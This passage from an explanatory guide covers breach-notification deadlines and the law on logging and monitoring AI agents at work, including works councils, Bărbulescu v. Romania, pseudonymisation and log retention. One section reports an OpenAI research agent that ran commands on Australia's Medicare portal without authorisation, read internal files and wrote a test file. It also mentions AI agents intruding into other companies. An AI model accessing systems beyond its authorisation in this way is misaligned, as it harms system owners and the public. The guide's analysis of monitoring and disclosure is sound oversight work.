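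| SEC Regulation S-P | Customers whose sensitive information is affected | The firm becomes aware that unauthorised access or use has occurred or is reasonably likely to have occurred | As soon as practicable, within 30 days |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | The FTC, if the event involves at least 500 consumers | The firm discovers that someone has acquired unencrypted customer information without authorisation | As soon as possible, within 30 days |

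Under the Board's guidelines, an organisation is "aware" once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A screenshot of the data from someone who received it provides that certainty, but an automatic alert usually doesn't, so the team has a short time to investigate. The 72 hours include nights and weekends, but an organisation that doesn't yet know everything can send the information in stages.

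The European Commission proposed changing this deadline in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The organisation would have 96 hours, and would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to create a high risk. The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it and the new text starts to apply. A team that plans for 72 hours will meet either deadline, but it should check the current text of Article 33 before relying on the high-risk threshold.

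Regulation S-P, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended in 2024, covers brokers, investment companies, registered investment advisers and transfer agents. A firm need not notify customers if a reasonable investigation shows that substantial harm or inconvenience is not reasonably likely. The firm's procedures must also ensure that service providers, which may include the supplier of the platform the agent runs on, report a breach of their customer information systems to the firm within 72 hours.

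The Safeguards Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers financial businesses outside banking, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. Firms notify the FTC under this rule, while US state laws generally determine when they must notify customers. The rule treats unauthorised access to data as acquisition of it unless the firm has reliable evidence otherwise, so a firm with gaps in its logs may have to report an event that better logs could have shown was not reportable. Both US rules protect customers' information, so an agent that exposes only the firm's own staff salaries would not trigger either.

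### The Australian Medicare portal

In Australia's Medicare incident, there was a delay between an agent's access and a decision by someone with the power to act. Medicare is the country's public health insurance system, and the agency Services Australia runs a website for its spending statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

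Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and turned to the Medicare portal. According to OpenAI's later email, the agent found that the server would run commands submitted through the public reporting page without a login. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. Human Resources Director's *AI data breach exposes gaps in Australia's government cyber defences* (2026) adds that the agent accessed non-public aggregate health statistics.

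OpenAI discovered this only after its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and it began to review old training and evaluation runs.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
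| The agency confirms the flaw and contacts the national cybersecurity agency | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office has been informed | About 19 September | 92 |
| The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI failed to detect the breach for 54 days, then chose to wait another 29 before notifying the Australian government. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. It then wrote to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that staff saw "a technical situation" and wanted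 to reach their technical counterparts. Kwon also said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to Pearlman (2026) in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The GDPR's rule on notifying in stages rests on the same idea.

Services Australia also lost time, as it checked the inbox once a day and the email went unseen for almost 36 hours. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a novel incident like this one, so officials did not consider the wider implications early.

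If the portal had held personal data and a rule like the GDPR's had applied, Services Australia's 72 hours to notify the authority would have ended on 13 September if counted from when the email arrived, 14 September if counted from when staff saw it, or 18 September if counted from when the agency confirmed the flaw. Organisations should plan for the earliest date, because not having read an email is a poor excuse for missing the deadline. The GDPR places the duty to notify the authority on the organisation responsible for the data. OpenAI's email could not have made Services Australia aware during the 29 days when only OpenAI knew.

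Governments and companies can usually agree on what an agent did long before they agree on how serious it was. Here, OpenAI and the Australian government agree there is no evidence that the agent accessed personal information, but other points are less settled. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), from the small technology site Novaknown, reported in September that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate Albanese's statement that the agent had written files to an internal server. The email that later became public does mention one small test file, which narrows the disagreement but doesn't show whether the agent wrote anything else.

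The attempt at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare is also open to interpretation. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI did not consider it serious enough to disclose because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Information Age, however, describes it as a failed attempt to reach non-public data. If that account is right, the institute had good reason to want to be told, because the same agent succeeded at its next target.

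OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff for an urgent review, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. According to Pearlman, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the committee that his company would have notified the government within days. But prompt notification depends on detection, and TechTarget reports that one of three intrusions by Anthropic's own models went undetected for months.

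Australia may introduce new reporting duties. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the government's plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends that officials consider time-bound reporting but sets no rule or start date. White reports that Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, argues that AI companies already underestimate how far existing law regulates them.

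Human Resources Director recommends that employers put notification deadlines in their contracts with suppliers. This is sensible and would help with an agent the employer has bought, but it would not have helped Services Australia, which was not dealing with OpenAI as a supplier. An organisation also needs a security address that someone checks around the clock, and a rule that any report of access to non-public files goes to a named decision-maker before the technical team has finished validating it.

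### An HR agent shows 300 salaries to the wrong team

Suppose a company in the EU runs an HR agent through a service account. At 09:10 on Monday, a logistics coordinator asks the agent how many people work in each grade in the sales division. She asks in her team's chat channel, which has 14 members. The agent replies in the channel with a table of the names, grades and salaries of 300 sales employees.

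| Time | What the company knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:40 | A team member sends HR a screenshot | Start the 72 hours now and call the data protection officer |
| Monday 09:50 | The table is still visible | Preserve the logs and the message, hide the table, and stop the agent from posting |
| Monday 11:00 | The agent used its service account; the coordinator's own login cannot open salaries | Save the session, revoke the account's tokens, and do not treat the coordinator as a suspect |
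| Monday 15:00 | The HR system released 300 records with three fields each and no bank details | List the people affected |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Nine members opened the table, one downloaded it, and nobody sent it outside | Classify it as internal exposure and ask all 14 members to delete any copies and confirm in writing |
| Wednesday 10:00 | A connector update gave the account access to pay; there is no sign of an attack | Notify the authority and tell the 300 employees |
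| Thursday 09:40 | The 72 hours end | Check that the notice was received, and send further facts as they emerge |
| The next week | Tests with invented employees return only headcounts | Restore the agent without access to salaries |

The decision on Wednesday is a judgement about risk. In separate guidelines, the European Data Protection Board gives the example of a list of 15 course participants sent by mistake to 15 former participants. The organisation only had to document that breach. In another example, an organisation emailed jobseekers the social security numbers of more than 60,000 people and had to notify both the authority and the people affected.

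The case of the 300 salaries falls in between. The company knows all the recipients and can ask them to delete the table, which reduces the risk. But nine people have seen what named colleagues earn, and they will still know it after deleting the table. If one member of the payroll team had opened the table and reported it at once, the company could reasonably have documented the breach without notifying the authority. With nine readers and a downloaded copy, notifying the authority is the safer choice.

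Salaries alone probably don't create the high risk that would oblige the company to tell the employees. It should tell them anyway, since they are likely to hear about it from one of the nine. The company should separately assess the risk to anyone whose entry showed sick pay or a court-ordered deduction, because those details can reveal an illness or a debt. If the risk is high, it should tell those employees on Monday afternoon, as soon as it has the list.

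## Laws that require monitoring and laws that limit it

The company whose HR agent posted 300 salaries could only identify the nine colleagues who opened the table because its systems record what employees do. Under European privacy law, an organisation is expected to keep some records of this kind, but the law also limits what they may contain and who may read them. US law restricts employers much less.

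### Whom a log can expose

A log of an agent's work can contain personal data about the people whose records the agent reads, the employees who prompt it, and anyone those employees mention in their prompts.

Suppose an employee asks an HR assistant, "How much sick pay would I get if I took three months off for depression?" A log that keeps the prompt links her name to a diagnosis she may not have told anyone at work about. Leaving out the prompt reveals less, but an entry showing that the assistant looked up her sick-pay entitlement and the policy on long-term absence still suggests that she is ill.

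A log can also expose people who have never used the agent. If it shows that a manager's agent opened an occupational health referral for someone on her team, anyone who can search the log can learn that the referral exists. But the people in the records have the most to gain from logging, because without it nobody could tell them whether someone had looked at their files.

People mentioned in prompts are the easiest to forget. *ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini* (Yalazay, 2026) describes a team lead who pasted a performance review into a free chatbot and asked for a more diplomatic version. The review named an employee and covered a health-related absence and the employee's relationship with a named colleague. Using the company's own assistant would have kept the text under the company's control, but the text might have ended up in a log where neither of the people named would think to look.

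The people whose records are read and the employees who read them can have conflicting interests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer and former employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S who wanted to know which staff had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the lookups, but not to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights and the bank took the employees' own rights into account. A company whose agents read personnel files should expect similar requests, so it needs a log that lets it disclose the date and purpose of a read without the user's name.

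### Duties that push towards monitoring

The duty to keep access logs follows from two broader rules in the GDPR, although no article states it explicitly. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and Article 5(2) requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate compliance with the data protection principles. An organisation that lets an agent read bank details but can't find out whose details the agent read would struggle to satisfy either rule.

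Regulators have started to apply these duties to AI. The January 2026 recommendations on generative AI from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD, 2026) call for continuous security monitoring. They also tell organisations to check, before signing a contract, how a supplier handles logs and usage data. The AEPD's guidance on agentic AI, as summarised by the privacy association IAPP, lists poor management of access to users' data among the risks.

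The US Safeguards Rule explicitly requires the firms it covers to have controls that monitor and log what authorised users do, and that detect when those users access customer information without authorisation or misuse it. Its definition of an authorised user includes an "agent", meaning a person who acts for the business. The monitoring requirement still clearly applies to an AI agent with delegated access, because what the agent reads is part of its user's activity. It applies less clearly to an agent using a service account, but the rule's separate duty to control access to customer information still covers that account.

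The Safeguards Rule does not require firms to keep the text of conversations. It generally requires them to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve that customer, unless they still need it for business or legal reasons. A log that copies customers' records could therefore hold data that the firm should have deleted.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at work.

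Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in areas such as employment and credit. It lists 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and advises checking which systems qualify. The 96-hour breach deadline, which belongs to a separate part of the same package, is still a proposal.

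Many HR and finance agents will never be high-risk. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists systems intended for:

- filtering job applications or evaluating candidates
- decisions on promotion, dismissal or terms of work
- allocating tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits
- monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour
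- judging a person's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud

A leave assistant that reports a balance is not on the list, but the software that monitors the agents could be, depending on what it evaluates. A model that checks whether an agent stayed within its task evaluates software. Giving each employee a risk score based on their prompts comes much closer to evaluating a worker's behaviour. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Baker McKenzie's *HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter* (2026), so an employer with a borderline system should check them.

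The six-month minimum in Article 26 applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise, and the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. The minimum therefore does not authorise an employer to keep every prompt for six months. The Act requires a high-risk system to record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but not the full text of every conversation. If a product does write prompts into its automatic log, the deployer may have to decide which law controls how long they stay there. Settling what the product logs is much easier before buying it.

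### A French fine for monitoring too much and tracing too little

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a small property company €40,000 on 19 December 2024. The company had installed software on some employees' computers to measure their work at home. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) reports that the software counted an employee as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity. According to Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025), the company could deduct pay for these periods unless the employee justified them or made up the time. The software also tracked websites and programs and took regular screenshots. The company also filmed staff on its premises continuously, with sound, to prevent theft.

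The CNIL found that the company had no lawful basis for using the software because it interfered too much with employees' rights. The company had also failed to inform employees properly and had not carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk analysis the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

The same company also had too little logging of access to its monitoring data. Several people viewed the data through one shared administrator account, so nobody could trace who had looked at it or what they had done. The CNIL treated this as a breach of Article 32. By the same reasoning, an HR agent's shared service account is a problem if nothing else identifies the user behind each query.

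This decision is only weak authority against logging prompts for security, because the company used its software to measure productivity and cut pay. It becomes more relevant if managers start using an agent's log to see who works late or who asks basic questions, because the prompts then serve much the same purpose as the screenshots did.

More enforcement is likely. The CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists employee monitoring as one of the three main subjects of its sanctions in 2025. Denmark's regulator planned targeted inspections of employee monitoring for 2026, and the Danish law firm NJORD includes access logging among the tools employers use to monitor employees.

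### Lawful basis, and why consent is weak

Under the GDPR and its UK version, an organisation needs one of six lawful bases to process personal data. One of these is consent, but according to the ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers*, it is not usually appropriate at work because employees may feel they have no choice. Employers are often tempted to use it because a tick-box is easy to add to an assistant's welcome screen. Employees must also be able to withdraw consent without suffering for it. If a company had to stop recording the sessions of anyone who withdrew consent to logging, the people most likely to misuse an agent could opt out of being monitored.

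A clause in the employment contract is rarely a better legal basis, because the monitoring would have to be necessary for the employer to fulfil its side of the contract. An employer can rely on legal obligation only if it can identify the law that requires the monitoring. European financial regulations similar to the Safeguards Rule could support logging on this basis, for example, but a general duty of security doesn't specify that the log should contain prompts.

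Most private employers will therefore rely on legitimate interests, which involves three tests. Applied to the leave assistant, they might look like this:

1. Purpose. The company wants to detect misuse of personnel files, which is clearly legitimate.
2. Necessity. It needs to know which user's session read which fields. Whether it needs the words of every question is much less clear.
3. Balance. Employees would expect a company to log access to personnel files. Many would object if they learned that the IT department could read their questions about depression.

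The company should assess the list of fields and the prompts separately, because it could pass all three tests for the list but fail the second or third for the prompts.

Failing to tell employees about monitoring can also undermine the legal basis for it. Baker McKenzie reports that Germany's Federal Administrative Court has confirmed that an organisation can invoke legitimate interests only if it has properly informed people of those interests. An employer that did not tell employees about its prompt log could not fix this later by writing a good legitimate interests assessment.

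### Health data and other special categories

Processing data about health, trade union membership, religion or any other special category requires an additional condition, and legitimate interests does not qualify. This requirement is probably the biggest legal obstacle to keeping every prompt.

It applies even to an employer that does not want to collect such data. The ICO gives the example of a bank that monitors all email to prevent fraud and is therefore likely to capture messages to union representatives or occupational health staff. The bank should identify a condition before it starts monitoring. An HR assistant is even more likely to receive health data, because employees use it to ask about sick and parental leave.

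Explicit consent has the same weakness as ordinary consent. The ICO suggests other conditions, such as substantial public interest in preventing or detecting unlawful acts. Employers who use that condition have to show that the monitoring is necessary for that purpose, and in the UK they usually also need a written policy. A finance company looking for fraud has a plausible case for using it, but a company that keeps questions about sick pay in case they prove useful does not.

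EU case law makes it hard to avoid the rules on sensitive data by calling the sensitive parts accidental. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data can belong to a special category even if it reveals sensitive information only indirectly, so the log entry about long-term absence might qualify. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that when an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing, unless an exception applies. An archive of unfiltered HR prompts closely resembles such a set.

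### Minimisation, notice and the DPIA

Data minimisation applies to the monitoring as well as to the agent. The ICO says employers should not monitor "just in case" and must choose the least intrusive way to achieve their purpose. For example, an employer that suspects a few people working from home of starting late can compare their timesheets with their login times and does not need webcam pictures.

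The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* is stricter about content. It says that monitoring the content of emails and messages would be difficult to justify if traffic data, such as the sender, recipient and time, would serve the purpose. If traffic data isn't enough by itself, the employer can use it to narrow the search. In the ICO's example, a recruitment agency that suspects workers of passing secrets to a competitor checks itemised call records first, then targets any further monitoring at the people those records point to.

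The guidance mentions chat functions but not prompts to AI agents, and it is under review because of changes in UK law. The same reasoning still applies well to such prompts. An investigator who wants to know who read 400 personnel files can start with the file names and users, then open the few conversations that remain unexplained.

Purpose limitation prevents an employer from quietly finding new uses for the log. In the ICO's example, an employer records who enters a server room and uses the records if equipment goes missing, but not to evaluate performance. An agent's log needs the same restriction in writing, because the employer would otherwise be tempted to use it as evidence in an appraisal.

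Before monitoring starts, an employer has to tell employees what it collects and why. An employee who reads "We may monitor our systems" wouldn't learn from it that someone could read her question about sick pay. The people she mentions need to be told too. The ICO says employers that record phone calls must tell callers as well as workers. Likewise, the privacy notice for customers should cover a support agent's log, and the notice for staff should explain that a colleague's prompt may contain data about them.

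The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) requires a data protection impact assessment for monitoring emails and messages. An employer would need a good reason not to do one for monitoring prompts, since an HR prompt can reveal at least as much as an email or message. The assessment has to cover customers and anyone else whose data the log captures. Employers should also seek the views of workers or their representatives, or record why they didn't. If a high risk remains that the employer can't reduce, it must consult the ICO before monitoring starts.

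Employees can ask for a copy of their data in the log, and can object to monitoring based on legitimate interests, though the employer may refuse if it has compelling reasons. The employer also has to take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate and should let employees explain or challenge the results. For example, an employee may need to challenge a log that records her agent's reads as her own.

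Secretly reading one employee's prompts is allowed only in exceptional cases. The ICO expects approval from senior management, a DPIA, grounds to suspect a crime or gross misconduct, and a strict time limit. French law is similar. Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025) describes a company that hid cameras to catch thieves and couldn't show that the measure was temporary and proportionate.

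### Bărbulescu v. Romania and prompt logs

*Bărbulescu v. Romania*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights, is the leading European judgment on employers reading employees' messages. Bogdan Bărbulescu had set up a Yahoo Messenger account on his employer's instructions to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his communications for just over a week. It then confronted him with a 45-page transcript of messages to his brother and fiancée, some of them intimate, and dismissed him.

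A smaller panel of the court found no violation in 2016. The Grand Chamber reversed that result in September 2017, finding that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his right to respect for private life and correspondence. It accepted that he knew about the ban on personal use, but he did not appear to have been told in advance how extensive the monitoring was or that his employer might read the actual messages. The ban wasn't enough, because "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

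The court listed six factors that national courts should consider. The right-hand column applies them to a log of prompts.

| Factor | Question about a prompt log |
|---|---|
| Notice | Did employees know, before logging began, that someone might read their words? |
| Extent | Does the log contain text or only times and file names, for how long, and who can open it? |
| Reasons | Which specific risk makes it necessary to read the text? |
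| Less intrusive means | Would the list of records and fields have answered the question? |
| Consequences | What happened to the employee, and did the employer use the log only for its stated aim? |
| Safeguards | What stops someone from opening the text without a valid reason? |

A company that stores every HR prompt under a one-line IT policy would probably fail for inadequate notice alone. Rewriting the policy would fix that, but the company would still have to justify the monitoring, which is harder. A Romanian court had justified monitoring Bărbulescu by citing possible damage to IT systems, liability for illegal activity online and the loss of trade secrets. The Grand Chamber called these reasons theoretical, since nothing suggested that he had exposed his employer to any of those risks.

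A DPIA that cites "insider threat" without further detail is open to the same criticism. A company can make a better case with evidence about its own agent, such as a test in which the agent retrieved salaries nobody had asked for. It would still have to explain why that evidence justifies reading the user's question as well as recording what the agent retrieved.

The Romanian courts never established when the employer first read the messages, and the Grand Chamber held that letting an employer read them at any stage of disciplinary proceedings would conflict with transparency. A company should therefore log when and why anyone opens a stored prompt. Otherwise it couldn't prove that its investigator had grounds for suspicion before reading the text.

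The European Court of Human Rights' question-and-answer sheet on the judgment, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), says employers may still monitor communications, and even dismiss people for private internet use, if there are adequate safeguards. The judgment binds states rather than companies, so it affects private employers through the national courts.

Whether a prompt counts as "correspondence" under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is an open question. Bărbulescu was writing to other people, whereas an employee who prompts an assistant is writing to software her employer provides, so the employer could argue that the company is the intended recipient. But the court has also protected information about an employee's internet use, which needn't involve writing to anyone, and Article 8 protects private life as well as correspondence.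 An employer would find it hard to show that Article 8 does not apply to an employee's question about depression.

### Works councils

Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which represents employees, to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed to" as covering any device objectively capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

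An HR assistant that records each user's prompts easily meets that test, and so does a gateway that records only users and times. If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The works council can also ask a court to stop an employer who goes ahead without agreement. Usually, the two sides write a works agreement that sets out what the log contains, who may open it and whether the employer may use it in disciplinary cases. Companies without a works council don't have this duty, but the GDPR still applies to them.

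In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their own private accounts. OpenAI might record what employees typed, but the employer could not see those records and so could not use them for monitoring. The result would probably be different for a company assistant whose prompts an administrator can search.

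This gives employers an incentive to let staff use private accounts, since doing so avoids negotiations. The employer would then have no log of what staff paste into a chatbot, which is much worse for personnel files and customer data than a log with agreed limits.

In France, employers must consult the works council and inform staff before they introduce a system that monitors employees' activity, according to Flichy Grangé. The council can object but, unlike a German works council, can't veto the system. The AI Act lets EU countries keep or introduce rules that protect workers better than its own, so employers that comply with the Act must still follow the national procedure in either country.

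### The United States

No general US federal law requires a private employer to have a lawful basis for monitoring its staff. The main federal limit is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which prohibits intercepting electronic communications but has broad exceptions. One party's consent is usually enough, and the company that operates an assistant can argue that it is a party to the conversation. Employers often add a login notice to make consent easier to prove. A separate exception lets the provider of a communications service access messages stored on it.

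These exceptions help employers less when an agent retrieves data from outside the company's systems. If an employee connects her personal email account to a work assistant, her employer shouldn't assume it may read everything the connector retrieves. Under federal labour law, employers also may not spy on employees' protected efforts to organise, even when employees use company equipment.

States add their own rules. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to give new employees written notice, have them acknowledge it, and post it where employees can see it. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. The law covers electronic transmissions and internet usage so broadly that an employer who logs prompts to an online assistant should give notice. It exempts certain processes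 that protect or maintain computer systems, but only if they don't target particular people. A log that lets investigators search by employee fits that exception poorly.

New York's rule doesn't require the monitoring to be necessary. California comes closer to the European approach. Its consumer privacy law has applied fully to employees of larger businesses since January 2023. Employers must tell staff what data they collect and how long they keep it, and employees can ask to see, correct or delete their data, with exceptions. Collection and retention must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose. Regulations in force since January 2026 also require a risk assessment for some processing, including automatically inferring an employee's performance or behaviour from systematic observation.

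California's wiretapping law generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, which can include customers as well as staff. A company that records a customer's chat with a support agent may need the customer's consent.

The table shows what an employer would have to do before logging prompts in five places.

| Workplace | Notice | Role of workers or their representatives | Must the monitoring be proportionate? |
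|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Works council, if there is one, must agree | Yes |
| France | Yes | Works council must be consulted | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Employer should seek their views | Yes |
| New York | Yes, in writing and acknowledged | None under the notice law | No |
| California | Yes | None under the privacy law | Yes |

A company with staff in all five jurisdictions can use one log format based on the strictest rules, or configure the log by country. Separate configurations are harder to maintain, and an agent used by a team spread across countries may put a New York manager's prompt about a German colleague into the less protected log, where the GDPR can still apply to the colleague's data.

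### Should the log contain full prompts?

Security teams have a good reason to want prompts in the logs. In the case of the 300 salaries, a log without prompts would show that the logistics coordinator's session retrieved the names and pay of everyone in sales. Her prompt asked how many people work in each grade, which shows that she never asked for salaries. Recording the prompt protects her from an accusation and helps the company find the fault.

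Investigators of a suspected prompt injection also need the text the agent read just before it changed course. The planted instruction is usually in an email or document the agent retrieved, rather than in the employee's question, so a company could preserve suspicious documents without storing everyone's prompts. It might lose the evidence, though, if the attacker deleted the original before anyone noticed.

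Regulators and worker representatives object to collecting everything for the sake of a few incidents. At the earlier rate of five serious cases per 50,000 daily sessions, a company that keeps prompts for 180 days stores nine million conversations, of which about 900 are serious cases. The other 99.99% include questions about illness, pay and colleagues. Employees who know their questions are stored may stop asking the HR assistant anything sensitive, or ask a private chatbot that the employer can't see.

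Public bodies have shown that an assistant can run while storing less of what users write and receive. The EDPS's *Data protection notice* (2026), from the authority that supervises data protection in EU institutions, covers an assistant called GPT@EC. The notice says the provider stores neither prompts nor answers for models running in the cloud, because the feature that could scan them for abuse has been disabled. The controller still processes figures such as how much text each user sends and receives, but the notice gives no evidence of how well anyone could investigate a leak with those figures.

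Under European law, an employer must have some way to trace who read personnel files through an agent. It can't read employees' prompts under a policy too vague to warn them, or freely use security logs in performance reviews. In Germany, a works council can insist on limits to monitoring even when the employer has a strong security case.

The law is much less clear on whether a company may store every prompt if it tells employees, locks the prompts away and opens them only after an incident. Security teams can point out that the number of people with access, the duration and the safeguards are all relevant under *Bărbulescu*, and that all three favour a locked archive. Under data protection law, however, storage is itself processing, so the company has to justify keeping each kind of data even if nobody ever reads it. For health data, it also has to meet one of the special conditions for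 processing such data.

Several developments in 2026 are relevant to this question but don't settle it. Baker McKenzie reports that Italy's regulator warned about an AI plugin that analyses the sentiment of employees' workplace messages. The warning is a reason to be careful about running similar analysis on prompts, even if the company collected them lawfully for security. The UK government has also begun consulting on workplace monitoring technologies, including whether employers should have to engage with workers before introducing them.

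Until a court or regulator is more specific, whether to store full prompts should depend on the agent. Routinely storing them is hard to defend for an assistant that handles employee leave, because the HR system can record which fields the assistant read and employees will inevitably tell it about their health. Storing them is easier to defend for an agent that can change suppliers' bank details or send payments, because the exact instruction may be the only way to distinguish fraud from a mistake and health data should rarely appear. The employer would still need to delete the prompts after a short period and strictly control who can open them.

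## Monitoring agents while collecting less about employees

An employer can find out who read personnel files through an agent without storing every prompt. Most signs of excessive access are in the metadata, meaning who used the agent, when, and which records and fields it read. The employer can avoid collecting much of the other data or restrict access to it, but each of these limits also hides some misuse.

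### What each restriction gains and costs

| Restriction | Privacy gained | Detection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Store record numbers and field names without the contents | The log is no longer a second copy of the personnel files | What a record contained that day, if someone has changed it since |
| Collect metadata before prompt text | Questions about illness or colleagues stay out of the log | What the user asked for |
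| Replace users' names with codes | Analysts can't easily follow a colleague's habits | Context, such as the user having just resigned |
| Open text only after an alert | Nobody reads ordinary conversations | Misuse that triggers no alert |
| Require two people to reveal a name | One curious administrator can't do it alone | Time, if the second person is asleep |
| Keep security logs in a store that managers can't open | Managers can't browse their team's activity | Odd patterns that only a manager would notice |
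| Ban the use of logs in performance reviews | Employees can ask basic questions without looking incompetent | Almost nothing, since investigations of misuse can continue |

Leaving out prompts weakens detection less than security teams tend to expect. Few of the signals described so far need the user's words, apart from the similarity between prompts, and counting the questions about each employee catches much of the same probing. The lack of prompts hinders later investigations more. In the case of the 300 salaries, the prompt cleared the logistics coordinator. That is a reason to keep the text for a few days, but a weak reason to keep it for months.

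Reviewers read far less if they open text only after an alert. In the earlier example, two rounds of automatic checks left about 32 alerts a day from 50,000 sessions. A reviewer who opened the text for all 32 would read 0.06% of conversations. For some alerts, the reviewer would need only the field names. The company would still be storing the unread conversations, so it also has to delete them quickly.

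In an emergency, such as an agent reading 100 employees' records a minute, an analyst can stop the agent without knowing who is using it. The software can revoke the tokens of "user 7F3A" without displaying the name, so the two-person rule delays only the company's conversation with that person.

### Replacing names with codes

Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes that someone can turn back into names only with information kept separately. An ordinary hash of an employee number is as easy to reverse as the hash of a salary, so the hash needs a secret key, held by someone who can't search the log.

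The company also has to decide how long each person keeps the same code. Changing the codes every month stops analysts from building a year-long picture of one employee, but it also hides slow copying. Suppose an alert fires when a user reads more than 500 different employees' records in a month. Someone who reads 400 new ones each month reads 4,800 in a year, but in a log with monthly codes this looks like twelve people who each stayed within the limit. For personnel files, a code that lasts as long as the log is probably better.

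Codes protect identities least well in small groups. If user 7F3A asks about the sales team's leave every Monday, coworkers can probably guess who that is. Also replacing the employee numbers in the log with codes makes guessing harder. A coded log protects nobody if the analysts can look up the same read in the HR system's log, which under delegated access contains the user's real ID. The company therefore has to restrict access to both logs and delete both.

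Microsoft's Insider Risk Management, the product behind the Risky Agents policy, pseudonymises users by default. Microsoft's *Get started with insider risk management* lists six role groups, two of which, Insider Risk Management and Insider Risk Management Admins, can change the product's settings, including whether names appear. A member of either group can therefore reverse the pseudonymisation without a second person's approval. Alerts that a company sends to other security tools through the product's export interface contain real usernames even when pseudonymisation is on.

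The product comes closer to a two-person rule for forensic evidence (recordings of a user's screen). An administrator requests a recording and a member of the Approvers group approves it. But members of the general Insider Risk Management group have both permissions. A company that wants two people involved can leave that group empty and use the narrower groups, as long as the Admins group always has a member.

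A company can also limit investigators to one region, so that, for example, only those responsible for Germany see German users' activity. However, according to Microsoft's table of permissions, regional investigators still have unrestricted access to the Content Explorer, where they can see the files and messages behind an alert.

Banning the use of security logs in performance reviews doesn't stop a poor review from raising an employee's risk score. This product's HR connector can import performance review actions and notices of improvement plans, which then help to trigger alerts. Several policy templates, including "Data leaks by risky users", require the connector. The agreement should therefore also cover the use of performance reviews in risk scoring.

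### How long to keep a log

A log can fully explain an incident only if it still covers the first access when someone saves a copy:

retention period ≥ days from first access to discovery + days needed to export the log

Suppose an agent reads the records of 4,000 employees over 40 days, 100 a day, and the company finds out 60 days after the incident began. If the company deletes log entries after 30 days, the log covers only the last ten days of the incident and 1,000 of the people affected. Investigators may mistake the oldest surviving entry for the start of the incident, look for the cause in the wrong month, and leave the other 3,000 people off the list of those affected.

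Studies of breaches give very different figures for the usual delay. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives a mean of 181 days to identify a breach. *M-Trends 2025*, from Google's security company Mandiant, gives a median of 11 days for intrusions it investigated in 2024, or 26 days when an outsider told the victim. The table compares these figures with two incidents described earlier and with common retention periods of 30, 90, 180 and 365 days.

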